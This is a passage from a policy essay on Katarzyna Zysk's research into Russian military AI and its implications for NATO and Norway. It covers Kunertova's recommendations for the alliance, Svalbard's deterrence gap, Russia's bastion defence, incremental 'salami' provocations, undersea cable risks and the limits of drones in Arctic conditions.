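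Neither text makes recommendations to NATO on monitoring, doctrine, civil-military innovation or technology controls, but her findings suggest some.

NATO should probably pay more attention to what Russia tests than to what it announces. According to official figures in the Chatham House chapter, a defence ministry commission assessed 120 innovation projects in 2019 and approved 42 for implementation, so a list of announced projects would overstate what reaches the troops. Some tests are public. In 2020, for example, the ministry tried out a rapidly deployable system that uses drones and underwater acoustic stations to detect small underwater targets, such as saboteurs and uncrewed vehicles. NATO can learn from an experiment like this what the armed forces want well before they receive a finished system.

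Zysk's point that new equipment is not enough without changes in doctrine presumably applies to NATO too. Agreeing on doctrine is harder with 32 members, so the alliance could easily buy software faster than it learns to use it.

In her work on civil-military innovation, Zysk finds that support from the top leadership has been key to overcoming the Russian military's resistance to change, but that heavy state funding has weakened competition. NATO governments could conclude that ministers should press the armed forces to adopt new technology but leave the choice of products to competition and testing. One Russian practice is also worth copying. The Chatham House chapter describes how, after industry had built robots that the services could not use, the ministry's innovation directorate set up channels to military commands and began sending staff to exercises and tests.

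Zysk notes that American restrictions on China's access to technology have also limited what Russia gains from working with China. Controls can therefore hurt Russia through its partners. But she also describes how Russia found substitutes in China after the sanctions of 2014, and foreign chips were still turning up in Russian drones years after the much tougher sanctions of 2022. This evidence supports using controls to raise Russia's costs and buy time, but it does not suggest that they could stop Russian military AI.

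Her chapter appeared in *Advanced military technology in Russia* (Chatham House, 2021), by Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues, and other parts of the paper gave NATO more direct advice. The chapter on AI urged the United States and NATO to develop the technology and skills to detect small tactical drones, which can evade air-tracking systems because they give off so little heat and electromagnetic radiation. This advice became more relevant when small, cheap drones became central to the war in Ukraine. The chapter also recommended studying Russian AI as part of Russia's wider way of war, which might combine jamming with deception for a greater effect than either would have alone. Elsewhere, the paper warned that exaggerating the Russian threat could lead Western armies to buy the wrong equipment, but that complacency was also dangerous.

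### NATO's plans and Kunertova's proposals

By 2021 the United States and some of its allies were improving their electronic warfare, protecting their command networks and investing in defences against drones. NATO has since made AI a larger part of its plans. It revised its AI strategy in July 2024 and adopted a strategy for implementing its digital transformation that October. The October strategy includes a "digital backbone" to support command and control on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. These plans do not show how well the systems will work in a crisis or how many allied units will have them.

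In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, Dominika Kunertova (2026) examines the risks of carrying out such plans, including how adversaries might attack the alliance's own AI. She worked with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist and drew on documents, interviews, a closed workshop and future scenarios. Her seven recommendations address several of the problems Zysk identifies.

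| Kunertova's proposal for NATO | Related point in Zysk's work |
|---|---|
| Set standards for continuous AI training of commanders, operators and policymakers | Experienced operators make it easier for an army to adopt AI |
| Maintain and rehearse secondary ways of transmitting information | Russia targets command networks and satellites |
| Write a code of conduct for dealing with AI companies | Commercial firms now drive much of the innovation |
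| Put military objectives before abstract benchmarks, and diversify early-warning systems | The targets of manoeuvring missiles are hard to identify |
| Agree on escalation thresholds and delegate some authority in advance | Dual-capable missiles endanger crisis stability |
| Treat the electromagnetic spectrum as a distinct layer of operations | Russia uses AI to choose which signals to jam |
| Show resilience while keeping sensitive AI systems opaque to adversaries | Russia's perceptions of Western AI will influence its response |

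The two analysts agree most closely about networks. Kunertova lists several ways to attack a military AI system: stealing the model, poisoning its training data, blinding its sensors, or damaging the data centres, cables and satellites that support it. The more NATO relies on AI, the more Russia could gain by attacking the infrastructure it already targets. Backup systems are therefore essential, but protecting equipment with shielding makes it heavier and more expensive at a time when armies want cheap weapons in large numbers.

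Kunertova is less worried than Zysk's Russian sources that AI itself will upset the strategic balance. She argues that its offensive use neither raises nor lowers the nuclear threshold, because governments respond to the target, the damage and the casualties. When participants in her workshop considered a hypothetical mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region, they preferred to respond with diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They found it politically unacceptable for NATO to use a nuclear weapon to disable the drones with an electromagnetic pulse. But the participants were policy experts and scholars meeting in Washington, so their answers are weak evidence of how Russian leaders would react. Kunertova also accepts that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for human error and miscalculation.

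Two of Zysk's proposals could worsen the problems she describes. Secrecy about NATO's AI would make it harder to attack. However, fear of Western AI is one of Russia's main reasons for developing its own, and the Chatham House chapter warns that Russian misperceptions of its rivals' advantages could influence how Moscow responds. Russia could more easily overestimate NATO's systems if it knew less about them. Delegating authority in advance would help NATO avoid paralysis, but it could also lead NATO to respond to a hypersonic launch before anyone knew what the missile was carrying. NATO could reduce these risks by keeping the technical details secret while stating openly what it uses AI for, and by delegating authority only for defensive measures such as jamming and interception.

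## What do her conclusions mean for Norway and the Arctic?

In her Arctic work, Zysk describes two dangers for Norway. In a major war, Russia would probably try to control the seas off northern Norway, and perhaps some Norwegian islands, to protect its nuclear submarines. Short of war, Russia can build up pressure in steps too small to bring in NATO. She says little about AI in either case, so readers must mostly connect this work to her AI research themselves, though the connection is reasonable for underwater drones, surveillance and jamming.

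### Kola, Svalbard and the Bear Gap

Norway and Russia share a land border of about 198 kilometres in the far north. Russia's Northern Fleet is based on the Kola Peninsula, on the Russian side, and its ports near Murmansk stay free of ice all year. Lisa Haseldine writes in the *Spectator* that the fleet has about two-thirds of the Russian navy's nuclear-powered ships, including at least 23 submarines.

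To reach the Atlantic, ships from Kola usually sail between the Norwegian mainland and Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago about 650 kilometres further north. The narrowest part is the Bear Gap, between the mainland and Bear Island, the southernmost of the Svalbard islands. Dodds (2026) explains in *Russia's push to control Arctic waterway presents Europe with a daunting challenge* that the shallow Barents Sea meets the much deeper Norwegian Sea there. In January 2026, Norway's defence minister said that tension between Russia and NATO was moving towards the Bear Gap from the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, Ummelas (2026) reported for Bloomberg.

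A treaty signed in 1920 gives Norway sovereignty over Svalbard but lets citizens of all the signatory states live and do business there on equal terms. Russia uses this right to keep a coal-mining settlement, Barentsburg, although the mining loses money. Article 9 of the treaty forbids naval bases, fortifications and any use of the islands for warlike purposes. Norway thinks its naval ships may still visit, but Russia has often objected to these visits. According to Wither's *Svalbard*, the Norwegian coast guard is the only constant presence at sea. NATO's Article 5 covers the islands as it does the rest of Norway.

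### What Russia would defend in a war

Zysk (2020), in *Russia's Military Build-Up in the Arctic*, argues that Russia has sought cooperation in the Arctic while arming itself there, and sees no contradiction in doing both. She therefore rejects two common views of the build-up, the alarmist one that Russia is preparing for conquest and the one that it is making overdue repairs after the neglect of the 1990s. Her later warning about Russian AI makes the same kind of argument. Her account of the Arctic still fits six years later, although Devyatkin (2026), in *Russia's 2026 Arctic Strategy*, finds that Russia is now more concerned with security and sovereignty while still committed to cooperation.

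In an earlier CISAC interview, *Russia's Arctic military build-up explained*, Zysk attributed the build-up to military strategy, economic development and domestic politics. Military strategy matters most for Norway. Submarines armed with nuclear missiles allow Russia to retaliate even after a surprise attack, so it has to protect them. Its plan for doing this is called the bastion defence.

In a crisis, the Northern Fleet would try to leave port before an enemy could destroy it there, and spread out through the Barents Sea and parts of the Norwegian Sea and the Arctic Ocean. Warships, aircraft and attack submarines would protect the missile submarines. Russia would try to control the inner part of this area, which in some scenarios includes Svalbard and Bear Island. Further south, as far as the Greenland–Iceland–UK gap, it could probably only make the sea dangerous for others. American reinforcements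 for Norway might have to cross that water, although Zysk doubted that Russia had enough ships and submarines to make attacks on the supply routes a priority.

In 2020 Zysk thought a major confrontation was unlikely to begin in the Arctic but relatively likely to spread there from elsewhere. Russian exercises support this. In 2013 Russia rehearsed what was probably a war with NATO on its western border and deployed the bastion defence in the north at the same time. During a naval exercise in August 2019, according to Norwegian intelligence, parts of the bastion defence reached down to the North Sea. So a war that began over the Baltic states could reach Norway within days, regardless of what Norway had done.

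Russia has also practised attacks on Norwegian targets. In March 2017, nine Russian warplanes simulated an attack on the intelligence service's radars at Vardø, near the border. Two months later, during an allied air-defence exercise, nine aircraft simulated an attack on its installations around Bodø. Zysk sees such flights partly as political signals. They also give the crews practice, and Norwegian commanders can't be sure which is the main purpose.

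### Svalbard's deterrence gap

Zysk wrote about Svalbard again in "Svalbard's Deterrence Gap", an article in IISS's *Survival* (2026). The treaty and her 2020 paper suggest where a gap in deterrence could lie.

Article 9 forbids Norway from fortifying Svalbard, so Norway would struggle to convince Russia that an attack there would fail. A threat to retaliate would deter Russia only if it believed that NATO would risk war with a nuclear power over remote islands with fewer than 3,000 inhabitants. Both obstacles are smaller in mainland Norway, where the government can station troops and far more people live.

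Her 2020 paper describes two factors that make the problem worse. Russian warships can wait near Svalbard on high alert for long periods, threatening a strike, without violating Norwegian sovereignty until they attack. Russia also uses civilian ships and ports for military purposes in the Arctic. It may do so simply to save money in a harsh region, but this makes military operations harder to recognise and could delay a response. If people claiming to be rescue workers landed, Norway would have to decide within hours whether it was facing an accident or an invasion.

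The allies have grown more worried about Svalbard. Lrytas' *Perspėja, kad Rusija nusitaikė į naują vietą ir jau ėmėsi veiksmų* (2026), a Lithuanian account of a *Politico* report, describes fears that Moscow might use the islands to test NATO. It also reports that the local authorities are investing in critical infrastructure and have prepared an evacuation plan. None of this shows that Russia intends to invade.

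Russia's current actions there are milder. They include information campaigns, coercive signals at sea, symbolic gestures and surprise visits that challenge Norwegian authority, according to *Hybrid threats in high latitudes* (Myklebost, Bones and Nilsen, 2025), a paper for Hybrid CoE, a Helsinki centre that studies hybrid threats. The paper recommends deterring such actions while making Norway more resilient through stronger institutions, public awareness and international cooperation.

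Other analysts disagree about how far to involve the military. In *The Russian threat in the Arctic is heating up*, De Vore and Harkness (2026) want Britain to lead a tighter regional security arrangement and strengthen the defences of Svalbard and the Bear Gap. In *Why Norway and Finland Should Preserve Two of Europe's Most Important Demilitarized Zones*, Peifer (2026) wants to keep the islands demilitarised. These positions are easier to reconcile than they sound, because Norway and its allies can strengthen patrols in the surrounding sea and forces on the mainland without building anything on Svalbard. That would leave the islands lightly defended, but it would deny Russia an argument that Norway had broken the treaty first.

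### One slice at a time

In October 2026, Zysk spoke at the Arctic Circle Assembly, a yearly conference in Reykjavik, about Russia's smaller provocations. Jonassen (2026), in *Defence researcher*, reports that she called them a "salami technique", in which Russia takes one small step at a time until the result "becomes a new normal". Russia does not try to hide these steps. It uses each one to test how much its opponents will tolerate, and if they do not impose serious enough consequences, that limit shifts.

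Her example was Germany, which had seen three years of incidents involving drones and explosives. She thought people might have called some of them terrorism in other circumstances, and that the reaction would probably have been stronger in the first year of the war. Reactions weaken because governments tend to compare an incident with the previous one, which was only slightly less serious, and not with what was normal in 2021, by which standard it would look outrageous.

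Zysk seems right about how tolerance grows, but her argument doesn't establish what NATO should have done. She asks whether a strong reaction to the first incident would have made Russia escalate or back down, and says that it is "difficult to know in hindsight". She also infers from the continuing incidents that Russia "presumably" finds the consequences acceptable.

Some incidents are accidents rather than deliberate tests of NATO. Her 2020 paper lists several disruptions of GPS signals in northern Norway between 2017 and 2019. The one in March 2018 apparently came from Russian troops jamming their own units in an exercise, whereas the jamming that autumn seemed directed at allied forces in NATO's Trident Juncture exercise. NATO could start the escalation it wants to avoid if it punishes Russia for an accident, but it would reward Russia by excusing every test as an accident.

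Zysk expects the incidents to have a cumulative effect. At some point, she says, Russia may do something that NATO will inevitably have to treat as an Article 5 case, and the question is what happens then. Article 5 applies to an "armed attack", and each ally then takes the action it considers necessary, which may or may not be military. If a cable off Svalbard were severed, the allies would have to agree on who cut it and whether cutting it was an armed attack before each decided how to respond.

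### Where AI comes in

In her 2021 Chatham House chapter, Zysk links AI directly to some of the capabilities that matter in the north. She writes that Russia is introducing AI into robots, command systems and surveillance to collect information and make decisions faster and more precisely. Russia also uses uncrewed vehicles under water, in the air and on land to support nuclear and non-nuclear missions. Research at ERA, Russia's military technology campus, includes AI and the acoustic detection of underwater objects.

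Zysk's most relevant example is the 2020 experiment with a rapidly deployable system for detecting small underwater drones and saboteurs. She doesn't place it in the Arctic or mention AI when describing it.

The Arctic paper discusses reconnaissance drones, electronic warfare and the nuclear-armed underwater drone Poseidon, but not AI. The salami argument does not depend on AI either. The points below about AI in the Arctic are therefore inferences from her work.

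A portable detection network would be useful to Russia around the Kola bases, where small underwater drones might be used to watch submarines leave port. Machine learning could help separate the faint sound of a drone from waves, ice, fish and fishing boats. If this worked well, Norway and its allies would find it harder to follow the fleet and would lose some warning time. The same techniques could help Norway detect Russian drones near its own cables and pipelines.

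Those cables and pipelines are a growing worry. *Hybrid Threats at Sea in The Arctic Have Become a Greater Problem* (Edvardsen, 2026) reports that the Norwegian research institute FNI considers maritime security, including possible sabotage, the region's greatest challenge. Lrytas says the allies know Russia is studying important cables in Arctic waters.

Autonomy would help a saboteur's drone find an undersea cable. GPS and ordinary radio do not work under water, so a drone on a long mission has to estimate its own position, and small errors add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone travels 400 kilometres and its error is 0.5 per cent of that distance. It would be two kilometres off and would still have to find a cable no thicker than an arm. To do that without help, it needs software that can recognise a cable in sonar or camera images. A drone also has no crew to arrest or question,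 which would make each small act of sabotage easier to deny.

A fishing boat can damage a cable with ordinary gear. One of the two communications cables between Svalbard and the mainland was damaged in January 2022, and The Watch's *Norway takes stand against Russian provocations in Svalbard* connects the damage to Russian trawlers. A trawler's presence above a cable doesn't prove that its crew meant to damage it, so Russia already has much of the deniability that an expensive autonomous drone would provide. AI would matter more for cables in deep water or under ice, which trawlers cannot easily reach.

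Zysk argued in 2020 that Russia could use jamming to degrade its opponents' command and surveillance systems cheaply and without provoking physical retaliation, and that its mobile jammers are hard to find. AI could help those jammers choose their targets faster, though the jamming that disrupted civilian flights in northern Norway did not require it.

### Drones in the cold

Russia's experience with drones in Ukraine will not transfer easily to the High North. Lithium-ion batteries deliver less energy in severe cold, so a small drone can't fly as far, and heating the battery uses some of the remaining energy. Ice on propellers and wings adds weight and reduces lift, and it can also cover a camera's lens.

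Drones that navigate by comparing camera images with stored ones also have trouble in the Arctic, because snow hides landmarks and the open sea has none. On much of Svalbard, the sun stays below the horizon for months each winter. A program trained to recognise vehicles in Ukrainian fields may do badly in these conditions until its developers have collected images from the Arctic.

Communications are also worse. Many communications satellites orbit above the equator, so from Svalbard they appear very low on the horizon or not at all, and users there need satellites in other orbits. Poor links make autonomy more valuable because a pilot may lose contact with the drone, but the cold leaves less power for the computer that would replace the pilot.

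Ice can stop underwater vehicles from surfacing to send a message or correct their position, but cold affects them less because seawater rarely gets colder than about minus 2 degrees. AI will therefore probably make more difference under the Barents Sea than above it, at least at first. Norway faces the same conditions, but its forces train in them every winter.

### Submarines and missiles still matter more

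There is a good case that AI is a minor issue in the Arctic. Russia would defend its missile submarines even without AI, and those submarines explain the bastion defence, Russia's interest in the Bear Gap and much of the danger to Svalbard. Zysk also gives great weight to long-range missiles such as the Kalibr, which lets small warships hit distant targets on land. Russia had trouble building large warships, so it put these missiles on smaller ones, which was cheap and did not need a breakthrough in AI.

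Recent studies also concentrate on the wider military balance. SIPRI's *Calibrating Deterrence* (2026) covers threats to strategic stability on NATO's northern flank, which Finland and Sweden extended by joining the alliance. Boulègue's *Frontline Arctic* (2026) describes Russia as turning the Arctic into a fortress and a frontline. AI-enabled sensors may help either side find a submarine, but responding to it still requires a ship, an aircraft or another submarine.

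This case is strongest for open war. Below that level, submarines and missiles do little to help Norway identify who damaged a cable or jammed an airport, while AI could help both the attacker and the investigator considerably. Norway therefore has reason to invest in surveillance first. Its 2024 long-term defence plan combines new frigates and submarines with long-range maritime drones, which seems sensible on Zysk's account of the threat. Spare cables and backup navigation would help whether a disruption came from an autonomous drone, a trawler or a careless Russian exercise.

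Surveillance alone will not deter Russia, however. If Zysk is right that Russia continues because it faces few consequences, Norway and its allies must also decide what to do once they know who is responsible. They could agree on penalties in advance, such as closing ports to certain ships, and increase them with each incident. Because Zysk is unsure how Russia would react, it would be prudent to start with penalties they can reverse.

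NATO's main new measure is Arctic Sentry, which it launched in February 2026 to strengthen its presence in the region. Finabel (2026) links the initiative to the Arctic's change from a quiet periphery to an arena of strategic competition, and considers Svalbard uniquely vulnerable. More allied ships and aircraft could help the allies get a reliable account of an incident sooner. They could also make it harder for Russia to isolate Norway, since an incident would be more likely to involve several allies. But the allies would still have to decide when to invoke Article 5.

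The alliance's unity may be a bigger problem than its equipment. In 2020 Zysk warned that the European Arctic could be a useful place to put pressure on NATO when American support and allied unity were uncertain. In January 2026, according to an AFP report on Space War, NATO's secretary general and the Danish prime minister agreed to strengthen Arctic security after President Donald Trump backed off his threats to seize Greenland, a Danish territory. *Deterring Russia in the Arctic* (Gricius, 2026) finds that NATO's deterrence in the region is growing stronger but questions its credibility, partly because Europe relies so heavily on the United States. Norway can't end that dependence soon, and the Norwegian Intelligence Service's *Focus 2026* (2026) expects a lasting confrontation in which Moscow counts Norway among its enemies. Norway therefore also needs plans for holding out in the north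 if American help comes late.
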